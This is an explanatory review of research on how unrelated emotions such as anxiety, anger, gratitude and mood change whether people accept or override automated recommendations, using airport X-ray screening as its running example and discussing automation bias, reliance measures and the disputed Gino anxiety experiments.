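# How unrelated emotions affect whether people accept or override automated recommendations

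## The question, the terms and the measures

In many workplaces, an automated system makes recommendations and a person decides whether each one stands. In airport security, for example, a screener looks at the X-ray image of a bag while a computer aid analyses the same image. The aid gives either an alarm, which means that someone should search the bag, or an all-clear. The screener supervises the aid and can accept or override its recommendation. Suppose the screener learns just before a shift that their child has gone into hospital, and is still frightened when the aid gives an all-clear for the next bag. The question is whether this fear, which has nothing to do with the bag, changes how often the screener accepts or overrides the aid's recommendations, and which of the aid's mistakes get through.

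Few studies have directly tested how unrelated emotions affect whether people accept or override automated recommendations. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) reviews what shapes the decisions people make with help from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and lists emotions among the psychological factors. The review also included factors from research on unaided decisions, so the listing suggests little more than that emotion might affect assisted ones. Most studies of automation did not measure emotion, and most experiments on emotion did not involve automation. Theories also disagree about whether a frightened screener would be more likely to accept or override a recommendation.

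### Which emotions count

An incidental emotion is present during a decision but caused by something unrelated to it. An integral emotion arises from the decision itself, its stakes, or the system that gives the recommendation. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, make much the same distinction and add that research on the two kinds has seldom overlapped. The two kinds of emotion often occur together. *The role of emotions in cancer patients' decision-making* gives the example of a patient who fears a diagnosis and is still angry about an argument with a spouse. The anger has no bearing on the choice of treatment, yet it can affect how the patient takes in information about it. *Incidental Emotions and Hedonic Forecasting* describes this as a carryover from one situation to the next, which according to one influential theory lasts until the situation that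 caused the emotion is resolved. On that theory, the screener whose child is in hospital would still be affected when the next bag arrives.

As a rough test, an emotion is incidental if the person would have felt it just as strongly while doing a different task. The screener would have been just as afraid for the child if they had been stacking shelves that morning, so the fear is incidental.

Fear of the machine is harder to classify. Suppose that last week the aid cleared a bag that turned out to hold a knife, and the screener has dreaded its all-clears ever since. The bag now on the belt did not cause the dread, and to a colleague it may look the same as the fear for the child. But the dread is integral, because its source is the system giving the recommendation. Such a fear can be useful. *How much Fear?*, a study of attitudes to wildlife conservation, points out that integral fear or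 anxiety can signal a need to proceed with caution, and a screener who distrusts an aid with a record of missed knives may simply be using evidence. A fear doesn't have to be useful to be integral, though. A screener who fears that the aid will one day take over the job also has an integral emotion, because the aid is its source, even though that fear provides no information about the bag.

Incidental emotion is easily confused with mood, trait anxiety, stress or fatigue. An emotion such as fear has an object, as when the screener is afraid for the child. A mood is more diffuse, usually lasts longer, and need not be about anything in particular. Västfjäll and colleagues count mood as incidental affect, so experiments on mood are relevant to the question. Trait anxiety is a standing disposition to feel anxious, and it differs more between people than between moments. A finding that anxious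 people defer more to a machine would not show that an hour of anxiety makes anyone else do so. Stress is the strain of demands that test a person's ability to cope. It may come from home, but a screener's stress may just as well come from the queue, which is part of the task. Fatigue is a loss of capacity after long work or poor sleep. It need not involve any emotion, although a parent who is afraid for a child in hospital will probably also be tired by the next day.

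Researchers describe emotions by valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is), arousal (how activated the person is) and appraisal (the judgement of a situation that goes with an emotion, such as how certain or controllable it seems). Appraisal is needed to distinguish fear from anger, since both are unpleasant and highly arousing. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* explains that fear goes with uncertainty and little personal control, and anger with certainty and control. Risk attitude is how willing a person is to take a gamble over a safer option, given what they believe about the odds. A screener might search more bags because weapons now seem more likely, which is a change in belief, or because they can no longer bear the chance of missing a weapon, even though they think weapons are as rare as before, which is a change in risk attitude.

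### Overrides and errors

The override rate is the share of recommendations that the supervisor rejects or changes. An employer can count it without knowing which recommendations were right, so it is easy to measure but doesn't show whether the supervisor's decisions were correct. Over-reliance means accepting wrong recommendations, and under-reliance means overriding right ones. Discernment is the ability to accept the right recommendations and override the wrong ones.

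Take 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and two supervisors who each override 20 of them.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of right recommendations (out of 80) | 16 | 4 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations (out of 20) | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 16 | 4 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |
| Errors at the end | 32 | 8 |

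With yes-or-no answers, overriding a right recommendation always creates an error and overriding a wrong one always removes an error. A therefore ends with 32 errors, 16 that A introduced and 16 that A missed, and B ends with 8, 4 of each kind. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 20 errors, so A's supervision makes the results worse and B's improves them, even though both override at the same rate. A overrides 20% of the right recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones, which is no better than choosing at random, while B overrides 5% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones.

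*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar calculation for an AI that is right 66.7% of the time. People who follow it in 66.7% of cases can be 100% or 33.3% accurate, depending on which recommendations they follow.

Fear could therefore affect the screener in two ways. The telephone call could worsen discernment without changing the override rate, turning a B into an A, and a manager who watched only that rate would notice nothing. It could also change the override rate while discernment stayed the same. If A began to override 40% of all recommendations, right and wrong alike, A would override 32 right ones and 8 wrong ones, and total errors would rise from 32 to 44.

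Errors also differ in their consequences. Accepting a false alarm wastes a few minutes on a harmless bag, whereas accepting a false all-clear or overriding a correct alarm may put a weapon on an aircraft. More over-reliance does not necessarily mean greater losses. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a computer simulation without human participants, found that on hard tasks over-reliance was higher with a poor AI than with a good one (0.280 against 0.119), but regret, the simulation's measure of the loss from reliance errors, was higher with the good AI (0.441 against 0.167). One reason was that the agents' own judgement was a poor alternative to the poor AI, so they lost less by deferring to it. These results do not show how real screeners behave, but they are a reason to record the kind of error as well as the number of errors.

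### Automation bias

Automation bias is one way that over-reliance comes about. It is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) used the term for two kinds of error that result from this tendency. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong instruction from the system, and an omission error by missing a problem because the system gave no alert.

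The early evidence comes from aviation. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, used a simulation involving an engine shutdown to compare two electronic checklists with the traditional paper one. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report the figures that made the study well known. When the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning, 75% did so, although cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake without any automated advice. The study shows that machine advice can lead pilots to disregard evidence in plain view, but it is a single simulation more than thirty years old, it did not test emotion, and its checklist has little in common with a modern image classifier.

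*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a later experiment that shows more of the trade-off. In it, 80 students flew simulated flights, some with an aid that told them when to respond to an event and some without one. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka's team had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map never did. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid was right about the other 88 events and helped them on those. An aid can therefore improve overall performance while causing mistakes that people would rarely make without it. The participants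 were students at a desktop computer, not professional screeners, and the experiment was not designed to study their emotions.

Jovchevski and colleagues insist that automation bias can occur only where evidence against the machine was available. A screener who accepts a false all-clear has over-relied on the machine in any case, but has not shown automation bias if the image contained nothing suspicious. They also distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. Emotion might affect either form, by cutting short the search for evidence or by changing how people interpret what they find, and counting errors does not show which form occurred.

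Asking people afterwards why they made a decision is not a reliable way to find out. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that in two later simulation studies, pilots justified shutting down an engine by recalling several fire indicators that had not been present.

### Measuring reliance

A supervisor who accepts a recommendation may have been about to give the same answer anyway, and then the acceptance reveals nothing about reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. They define the level of reliance as a conditional probability:

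Pr(the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation | the AI's recommendation differs from the human's)

To apply such a definition, an experimenter needs to know what the person thought before seeing the machine's answer. Participants therefore usually answer, see the advice, and answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people's reliance on AI matches its correctness, and 20 of them used this two-step procedure.

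*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the disagreements into four outcomes. When the first answer was right and the advice wrong, a person can keep the answer (correct self-reliance) or give it up (over-reliance). When the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the person can change it (correct AI reliance) or keep it (incorrect self-reliance). Relative self-reliance is correct self-reliance as a share of the first two outcomes, and relative AI reliance is correct AI reliance as a share of the last two. A person with perfect discernment scores 1 on both.

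This sense of over-reliance is narrower than the ordinary one. If a screener who would have missed the knife without advice accepts a false all-clear, that is over-reliance in the ordinary sense, but the four-way scheme does not count it because the advice changed nothing. Of the 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis place ten under the ordinary view, ten under the narrower one and two under a third, which asks whether the technology's influence on the person was good or harmful. Results can differ between studies simply because they define over-reliance differently. In a working screening lane, often only the ordinary definition can be used, because the screener sees the image and the recommendation together and nobody records a first answer.

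Eight of the 22 experiments in their review reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the agreement or the switch was appropriate. Trust ratings do not show this either, since a person can express great trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. An emotion might also raise trust on a questionnaire without changing behaviour. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay participants or crowd workers, who have less at stake than a screener does.

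Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure the pull of advice more finely. The weight of advice is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 50 has moved 10 out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because the possible distance is zero. The measure separates the response to advice from the judgement that came before. If fear lowers the first estimate to 30 and the same advice brings the person to 45, the final answer has changed but the weight is still 0.5, so fear changed the first estimate but not the use of advice. The weight does not show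 whether moving toward the advice made the answer more accurate, since in the first example it is 0.5 whether the true value was 60 or 40.

### Producing an emotion in the laboratory

A direct test of the screener's case would have to assign people at random to a frightening or a neutral experience, then have them judge bags with an aid whose mistakes the experimenter has planted. Random assignment spreads naturally anxious people across both groups. The experience is called an emotion induction, a procedure meant to produce a given emotion. Experimenters may not phone participants with bad news from home, so they commonly use film clips, music or pictures, or ask participants to recall a personal event.

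The method used to induce an emotion can affect the result. *Do incidental positive emotions induce more optimistic expectations of decision outcomes?*, an experiment on risky choice with no automated adviser, used pictures because recalling a scene or watching a video can take up mental resources and so affect the decision task that follows. This problem is greater when the task is to check a machine. A participant who is still thinking about a painful memory may check less closely, and the experimenter would then mistake the effect of distraction for an effect of fear. Having a comparison group recall a dull event for the same length of time reduces the problem, though a dull event is easier to put out of mind. Pictures avoid much of the problem, but seeing a frightening picture is very different from having a child in hospital.

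A manipulation check measures whether the induction produced the intended emotion, typically by asking participants to rate how afraid, angry or cheerful they feel. Without one, a finding of no effect is nearly impossible to interpret, because fear may not change the use of advice or participants may not have been afraid. A check that covers several emotions can also show that a clip chosen to induce fear mostly produced disgust. The check is difficult to time. Ratings taken before the task may remind participants that the clip caused their feelings, while ratings taken afterwards may be too late to measure an emotion that has faded, or may include emotion caused by the task, which is not incidental.

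## The view that anxious supervisors lean on advice

Anxious people may doubt their own judgement and give more weight to someone else's. If so, the screener whose child is in hospital should be less sure of their own reading of the X-ray image and override the aid less often than usual, whether it gives an alarm or an all-clear. The most direct evidence comes from eight experiments reported in *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012). In all eight, participants believed that the advice came from another person, so the results may not apply to advice from a machine. More seriously, two of the three authors say they have no data with which to reproduce any of the results.

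### The argument in four steps

The argument starts from the premise that anxiety makes people feel highly uncertain and in little control. Brooks's dissertation, *Worry at Work* (2013), which reports the eight experiments in full, treats fear, worry and nervousness as forms of anxiety, so the screener's fear for the child counts as anxiety.

In the second step, this uncertainty lowers people's confidence in their own judgement. According to one theory, people treat their feelings as information about whatever they are judging, even when the feelings have another cause. The screener feels unsure, looks at a cluttered bag, and concludes that they cannot read the image, although the news from the hospital has no bearing on their skill. Some support for this step comes from research on negotiation rather than advice. In four studies, Brooks and Schweitzer found that anxious negotiators made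 lower first offers and left the bargaining earlier, and that a strong belief in their own negotiating ability protected them from these effects.

Third, people with less confidence in their own judgement give more weight to advice. People usually give advice too little weight. Tzioti's *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice* reports that they move about 25% of the way towards an adviser's opinion on average. One explanation is that they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Someone who starts to doubt their own reasons has less cause to favour them.

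Researchers unconnected with the eight experiments have also found support for this third step. In three studies with 793 participants in total, Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich, in *Some people heed advice less than others*, found that people high in agency, a dimension of personality that covers assertiveness and competence, took less advice, and that how competent they thought they were explained the link. Kalker (2020), in *Influence of Emotions on Advice Taking and Emotional Intelligence as Potential Moderator*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, reviews similar findings that people with more power and narcissists were more confident and took less advice. These studies suggest that confidence matters, but personality and power last much longer than an emotion, so the findings don't show that brief anxiety lowers confidence enough to change anyone's use of advice.

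The last step in the argument is that anxiety makes people worse at telling good advice from bad. A confident person who thinks a jar holds between $18 and $22 in coins will reject advice that it holds $30. An anxious person who thinks it could hold anything from $10 to $35 may find the same advice plausible. Similarly, a screener who is sure that a dark shape is a hairdryer can recognise a false alarm, while one who can't tell a hairdryer from a gun has no grounds for rejecting either recommendation. This step could fail even if the third one holds, because a person might give more weight to all advice and still tell good from bad.

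### What the anxiety experiments found

In most of the experiments, participants made a first estimate, went through an emotion induction that the experimenters presented as a separate study, and then saw another person's estimate before giving a final answer. Since the first estimate came before the induction, the emotion could affect only the revision.

In Experiment 1, 102 students twice guessed the weights of three strangers from photographs, earning $1 for each final guess within ten pounds of the truth. Between rounds, they watched either a clip of a mountain-climbing accident or a documentary about fish. Anxiety ratings averaged 6.83 after the accident clip and 1.75 after the fish documentary. When the experimenters offered to show them someone else's estimates, 90% of the anxious group accepted, compared with 72% of the neutral group. Among those who accepted, the average weight of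 advice was 0.55 in the anxious group and 0.39 in the neutral group. The emotion induction accounted for about 13% of the variation in the use of advice that other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.13).

The second comparison leaves out people who declined advice, and more of them were in the neutral group, so the remaining groups may have differed despite random assignment. Experiment 2 avoided this problem by showing the advice to everyone. It also added a third group, who watched a clip of a man being treated unfairly, intended to make them angry. Among the 127 students, the average weight of advice was 0.51 for the anxious group, 0.36 for the neutral group and 0.21 for the angry group. Confidence followed the opposite order, at 3.21, 4.09 and 4.84 on a seven-point scale. Anxiety and anger are both unpleasant, so unpleasantness alone cannot explain why one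 raised the use of advice and the other lowered it. The difference fits the argument from appraisal, since anger is associated with certainty.

Experiment 3 used a different task and a different way of inducing emotion. Seventy-nine students had three minutes to solve a mathematical problem with five possible answers while listening through headphones to the theme from *Psycho* (the anxious group) or a piece by Handel (the neutral group). They first received a note from a supposed earlier participant recommending one of the answers. The anxious group chose the recommended answer 68% of the time, and the neutral group 41%. The problem was so hard that none of the 35 people in a pilot study solved it in three minutes. Participants therefore had little basis for judging the recommendation themselves, which makes the result less relevant to a trained screener.

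In Experiment 4, the researchers tested another explanation, that anxious people take advice because anxiety leaves them less able to think. They asked 122 students and other adults to write about either a time they had felt very anxious or how they usually spent their evenings. Participants then did a Stroop task, naming the colour of a word's lettering when the word itself named a different colour. Anxiety slowed them on this task and raised the weight of advice from 0.36 to 0.61. However, slower participants did not take more advice, while less confident participants did.

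In each experiment that measured the use of advice, the researchers used mediation analysis to test whether confidence explained the effect of anxiety. They first estimated how strongly anxiety predicted the use of advice, then added confidence to the calculation and checked how much of the relationship remained. In Experiment 2, the standardised coefficient for anxiety fell from 0.29 to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. In Experiment 4, it fell from 0.34 to 0.18, so some of the effect remained unexplained.

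This pattern fits the idea that anxiety acts through confidence but doesn't prove it, because the researchers measured confidence and did not manipulate it. Half the participants in Experiment 2 rated the accuracy of their first estimates only after revising them, and someone who has just moved towards an adviser's number has reason to call the earlier one inaccurate. The researchers found no difference between people who gave these ratings before and after revising, which makes it less likely that revising lowered the ratings. A stronger test would restore the confidence of some anxious participants, perhaps by telling them that their first estimates were good, and see whether they then took less advice.

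Another problem with Experiment 3 is that Brooks's account describes anxiety as lowering confidence but gives a higher average confidence for the anxious group (3.62) than for the neutral group (3.00). The regression table for the experiment also shows that anxiety lowered confidence, so someone most likely swapped the two averages. The original data would show whether this happened.

### Bad advice and biased advisers

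The last four experiments (5a, 5b, 5c and 6) tested whether anxious people can tell good advice from bad. Participants in 5a only rated the quality of estimates of how many coins were in a jar, while those in the other three used advice to revise their own estimates.

| | Anxious, better advice or adviser | Anxious, worse advice or adviser | Neutral, better advice or adviser | Neutral, worse advice or adviser |
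|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5a: rated quality of a reasonable or unreasonable estimate (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 5.29 | 5.44 | 3.86 |
| 5c: weight of advice from an adviser accurate 80% or 50% of the time | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 6: weight of advice from an adviser without or with a conflict of interest | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

In all three experiments, neutral participants marked down the worse advice or adviser, but anxious participants hardly did. The result was clearest in the rating experiment, which had 103 American adults. Anxious participants rated the unreasonable estimates almost as highly as the reasonable ones, even though the unreasonable estimates were far above what most people in a pilot study had guessed.

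Rating advice is different from acting on it, and only Experiment 5b, with 189 students, both varied the quality of the estimates and measured how far people moved towards them. The reasonable estimates were on average $2.30 below the true value, and the unreasonable ones were either $5.29 above it or $9.90 below it. Anxious participants gave all three kinds of estimate about the same weight, while neutral participants gave less weight to the unreasonable ones.

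That contrast does not establish that anxiety weakened discernment, because a difference can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the groups do not differ reliably from each other. The relevant test is the interaction, which measures whether advice quality affected anxious and neutral people differently. In 5b the interaction fell short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.08). The overall effect of anxiety was much stronger, with a partial eta squared of 0.24. Anxious participants gave more weight to advice in general, so bad advice would have influenced them more even if their discernment had not changed.

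In Experiments 5c and 6, the advisers' estimates were the same whatever participants were told about the adviser, so the experiments tested whether people responded to a warning, not whether they recognised a bad estimate. In 5c, with 118 students, the warning was that the adviser had a poor record, and the interaction was significant but small (partial eta squared 0.04). Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that information about the likely quality of the advice was the only unique predictor of how much weight people gave it. If the 5c result is sound, anxious people neglected the kind of information people ordinarily depend on most.

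In Experiment 6, the researchers told some of the 139 students that the adviser would earn $1 for every 25 cents by which the student's final estimate exceeded the true value. Among all participants, the interaction was again marginal (p < 0.07). It became significant when the researchers looked only at people whose first estimate was below the advice. That restriction is reasonable because an adviser with this incentive would want to push estimates upwards, but it removes about half the sample and gives the researchers another chance to find an effect.

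If anxiety makes supervisors override fewer automated recommendations without changing their discernment, it would help those whose overrides are mostly mistaken and harm those whose overrides are mostly correct. In the previous section, supervisor A ended with 32 errors and the more discerning B with 8. Suppose that anxiety makes each of them override 10 of the 100 recommendations instead of 20, with the same mix of right and wrong ones. A now overrides 8 right recommendations and 2 wrong ones, and A's errors fall from 32 to 26. B overrides 2 right ones and 8 wrong ones, and B's errors rise from 8 to 14.

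In the experiments, too, whether relying on advice helped depended on how good the advice was. In Experiment 1, the advice was within 5% of each person's true body weight. Someone who thinks an adviser is as well informed as they are should give the advice a weight of 0.5, and the anxious group's 0.55 was closer to that than the neutral group's 0.39. Brooks makes no general prediction about accuracy, because whether greater reliance helps depends on how good the first estimate was, how good the advice is, and how much weight the person would otherwise have given it.

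### Anger, gratitude and a rival explanation

Four years before the anxiety experiments appeared, Gino and Schweitzer reported in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* that two other incidental emotions, anger and gratitude, changed how much people used advice. Their first experiment used the same task of guessing people's weight from photographs. Each of the 109 students watched a clip of a man being treated unfairly, a clip of a man receiving an unexpected favour from his co-workers, or the documentary about fish. The average weight of advice was 0.17 for the angry group, 0.27 for the neutral group and 0.55 for the grateful group. A second experiment with 107 participants produced almost the same averages (0.18, 0.26 and 0.52).

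Grateful participants also gave more accurate final estimates than the others. This was expected because the advice was always within ten pounds of the truth, so anyone who moved towards it was likely to improve. Gratitude could have made people less accurate if the advice had been bad.

Gino and Schweitzer attributed their results to trust. They argued that anger and gratitude are usually responses to what other people do, so people easily carry them over into judgements of an adviser. The later explanation for anger in Experiment 2 was different: angry people supposedly took less advice because they were more certain of their own estimates. Both could be true, since one concerns the adviser and the other concerns oneself. They have different implications for automation, but a record of overrides would look the same in either case. A screener who is angry about an argument at home might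 override the aid because they trust it less or because they are surer of their own eye.

In *Emotions in advice taking*, De Hooge, Verlegh and Tzioti (2014) proposed a simpler scheme with two dimensions: whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it concerns oneself or someone else. Pleasant feelings about others, such as gratitude, make people more receptive to advice, and unpleasant ones, such as anger, make them less receptive. The pattern reverses for feelings about oneself, so a person who feels ashamed takes more advice than one who feels proud. De Hooge and her co-authors found that the adviser's perceived ability accounted for the combined effect of the two dimensions.

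They tested the scheme in five experiments, which Kalker describes. In the first, participants were told that the group's answer had been chosen at random from other participants' answers. Some lost a chance at a bonus because that answer was wrong, and others won one because it was right. The angry losers took less advice than the grateful winners. In the second, participants learned that they had done worse or better than others on an intelligence test, and those who felt shame took more advice than those who felt pride. Kalker points out that neither experiment took account of what people favoured before they heard the adviser's choice. The third experiment measured the weight of advice and found the same pattern, and the fourth extended it to pleasant and unpleasant memories in general.

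The fifth experiment bears most directly on the argument from uncertainty. People who were angry with themselves took more advice than people who were angry with someone else. If anger makes people certain regardless of its target, both groups should have resisted advice. A defender of the confidence explanation could reply that anger at one's own mistake also lowers confidence, in which case both accounts predict the same result.

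The two accounts could still make different predictions about anxiety. If uncertainty is what matters, a screener who is anxious about failing a driving test and one who is anxious about a neighbour's threats should both take more advice. Under de Hooge and colleagues' scheme, fear about the test concerns oneself and should increase the use of advice, while fear of the neighbour concerns another person and might reduce it. A parent's fear for a sick child is harder to classify, because it concerns someone else but doesn't imply any criticism of them. An experiment that varied what people were anxious about, while keeping the strength of their anxiety constant, would help decide between the accounts.

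### The missing data

In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard University placed Francesca Gino on administrative leave and asked for the retraction of four articles she had co-authored, citing concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and has sued Harvard. Six of her co-authors, including Schweitzer, then set up Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators could state who had supplied the data for each study, how they were obtained, and who still had them. The organisers contacted 143 co-authors about 138 papers. They publish the answers without evaluating them and make no allegation about either of the papers on emotion and advice.

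On Many Co-Authors' page for the anxiety paper, *Anxiety, Advice, And The Ability To Discern*, Brooks and Schweitzer both say that Gino was involved in collecting the data for Experiments 1, 2, 3, 5b and 6, and that they do not know about 4, 5a and 5c. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the eight experiments. Schweitzer says he never had the raw data, while Brooks says she once had it for 5c but no longer does. On the page for the earlier paper, *Blinded By Anger Or Feeling The Love*, Schweitzer says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, that he never had the raw data, and that he cannot reproduce the results.

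On the site, involvement includes running a study through Gino's account on a survey platform, managing the assistant who ran it, or receiving the data from someone else. So a "yes" is not evidence that anyone altered the data, and researchers often lose old files for ordinary reasons. Only Brooks and Schweitzer answered, so Gino may have the data herself. But neither co-author can check the published figures, including the apparently reversed averages in Experiment 3. Readers also can't set aside the experiments in which Gino was involved and rely on the rest, because her co-authors don't know whether she was involved in those too.

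Neither Brooks nor Schweitzer has added a statement to the site about whether the anxiety paper should be retracted. In October 2025, the Ovid database's entry for Gino and colleagues had no retraction or correction label in its title. This is only weak evidence that the paper has not been retracted or corrected, because a notice may appear elsewhere. For the 2008 paper, even the absence of a label is unconfirmed.

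The missing files would matter much less if independent researchers had replicated the effect of anxiety, but none seem to have done so. In 2020, Kalker counted only three papers on how different emotions affect the use of advice, and Gino co-wrote two of them. The third, by de Hooge and colleagues, supports the difference between anger and gratitude but does not test the claim about anxiety.

Kalker's own experiment tested anger and gratitude again. Kalker recruited 342 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, but 57 left early and 133 gave unusable answers. The analysis covered 151. Participants guessed the weights of five people in photographs, then wrote about an event that had made them angry or grateful, or about a normal day. They then saw the true weights, presented as another person's estimates, and revised their guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.31 for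 the grateful group, 0.29 for the neutral group and 0.28 for the angry group, differences that were not statistically significant.

The neutral group is a poor comparison because people who wrote about a normal day reported as much gratitude as neutral feeling. But the angry and grateful groups did feel the intended emotions, so they can be compared directly. The difference between angry and grateful groups was 1.66 standard deviations in the first 2008 experiment, while the averages reported in Kalker's imply a difference of about 0.17. With around 50 people in each group, Kalker could easily have missed a small effect but should have detected one as large as the original.

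Kalker told participants in the angry and grateful groups to imagine that the advice came from the person they had just written about, which might also have been expected to strengthen the effect. This attached the emotion to the adviser, so it was no longer strictly incidental, and anger at an adviser should reduce the use of advice at least as much as anger at a stranger in a film. The online setting, the use of writing to induce emotion and the many excluded participants may explain part of the discrepancy. A 2026 study of anger, gratitude and age is part of the evidence that such effects are small or absent.

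## The view that mood colours trust in the machine

People may trust a machine more when they are in a good mood and less when they are in a bad one. If so, a cheerful screener will accept more of the aid's recommendations than usual, and a gloomy one will override more of them. Fear is unpleasant, so the screener whose child is in hospital should trust the aid less and override it more often, which is the opposite of the prediction from self-doubt. The main experiment behind this view tested X-ray screening with a machine as the adviser, so it is much closer to the screener's case than the experiments on anxiety and human advice.

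### How a mood could affect trust

One theory holds that people use their feelings as information. Schwarz and Clore (2003) explain in *Mood as Information* that people who judge something implicitly ask themselves how they feel about it, and may mistake a mood they already had for a reaction to it. For example, a screener who is cheerful after a good weekend might feel comfortable with the aid's recommendation and let it stand. This can happen without conscious reasoning, because people treat whatever comes to mind as relevant unless something makes them doubt it.

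The argument about anxious supervisors relied on the same theory, but there the feeling affected the screener's opinion of their own skill, whereas here it affects their opinion of the aid. A frightened screener judges both, and the theory alone doesn't predict which opinion the fear will lower. If it lowers both equally, the override rate may not change.

Schwarz and Clore expect moods to mislead people more than specific emotions do. People who are angry or afraid usually know why, so they are less likely to mistake the feeling for a reaction to something else. Anger may affect unrelated judgements most after it has faded into an irritable mood with no obvious source. By this reasoning, the screener's fear just after the telephone call might affect trust in the aid less than the low mood that remains the next day.

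The second theory is the affect infusion model, which the psychologist Joseph Forgas published in 1995. According to this model, mood affects a judgement most when the person has to construct it. A screener who has worked with the same aid for five years can recall an existing opinion of it. A new screener has to form one, and mood can influence that opinion in two ways. The screener may judge the aid by how they feel at the time, or the mood may bring matching memories to mind, so that a gloomy screener thinks of computers that have failed.

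The model therefore predicts that mood matters most when a system is new. Research on trust between people gives this some support. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (Zieger, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Dunn and Schweitzer in which happy people trusted an unfamiliar person more than sad people did, and sad people more than angry people. Emotion made no significant difference when they already knew the person. *Scared to Trust?* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern from an earlier experiment with an automated system, in which mood affected trust most at the start and the effect faded as people used the system.

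### The weather study

Schwarz and Clore first tested their theory in two experiments on life satisfaction, published in 1983. They wanted to rule out the possibility that mood affects such judgments only through memory. If sad people rate their lives poorly because sad memories come to mind, telling them why they feel sad should make little difference, since the memories remain. If they instead use the feeling itself as evidence, they should disregard it once they think it has an irrelevant cause.

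In the first experiment, participants described a happy or a sad event from their lives in detail while sitting in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The experimenters told some of them that earlier participants had felt tense and depressed in the room, or elated in it. People who had recalled a sad event were less satisfied with their lives, unless they could blame the room for how they felt. Those who could blame the room had also recalled a sad event, so the memory alone could not explain the difference.

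In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned students on sunny or rainy days, pretended to be calling from out of town, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students were more satisfied on sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked, as an aside, what the weather was like. In both experiments, naming a cause changed the answers only of people in bad moods. Schwarz and Clore had expected this, because people seem to feel more need to explain a bad mood than a good one. If the same is true of supervisors, remembering a bad journey to work may stop a gloomy screener from distrusting the aid because of that mood, but remembering a good weekend may not stop a cheerful screener from trusting it too much.

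Later research has cast doubt on the effect of the weather. In *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, Lucas and Lawless (2013) examined the answers of more than a million Americans over five years and found that most daily weather conditions were unrelated to life satisfaction. In *Subjective wellbeing*, Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016) used data that followed the same people over time and reported robust evidence that day-to-day weather does matter. A post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, treats their paper as a replication of the weather study but concludes that existing data are overwhelmingly inconsistent with an effect of current weather. Both conclusions could be roughly right if the effect is real but tiny, because a large enough survey can detect differences that a small telephone study would almost certainly miss.

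The same post adds that the theory may be correct even if the weather result is not. Schwarz argued similarly, in an email the post describes, that the 1983 study was about people mistaking the source of their mood and not about weather. That's a fair point, but if the weather barely changes how satisfied people say they are, then asking about it has almost no effect to remove, and the second experiment gives little support to the theory. However, the sunny days that Schwarz and Clore chose were the first two of spring after a long grey spell, and they may have lifted students' moods far more than an average sunny day does. The experiment in the soundproofed room doesn't depend on the weather.

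### Mood and an X-ray aid

*Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (Merritt, 2011) applied the affect infusion model to automation. Participants watched video clips chosen to produce a positive or negative mood, then screened X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated aid. At five points, Merritt measured how much they trusted, liked and relied on the aid, and how accurate they thought the aid and they themselves were.

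Merritt analysed these measurements with a structural equation model, a statistical method that estimates many relationships at once. Happier participants trusted and liked the aid more throughout the task. Early on, only liking significantly predicted reliance, so people seem to have followed the aid partly because they liked it, whatever they thought of its accuracy. Later in the task, trust predicted it. Neither the perceived accuracy of the aid nor participants' view of their own accuracy had a significant direct effect on reliance at any point, though believing that the aid was accurate may have mattered indirectly, by raising trust.

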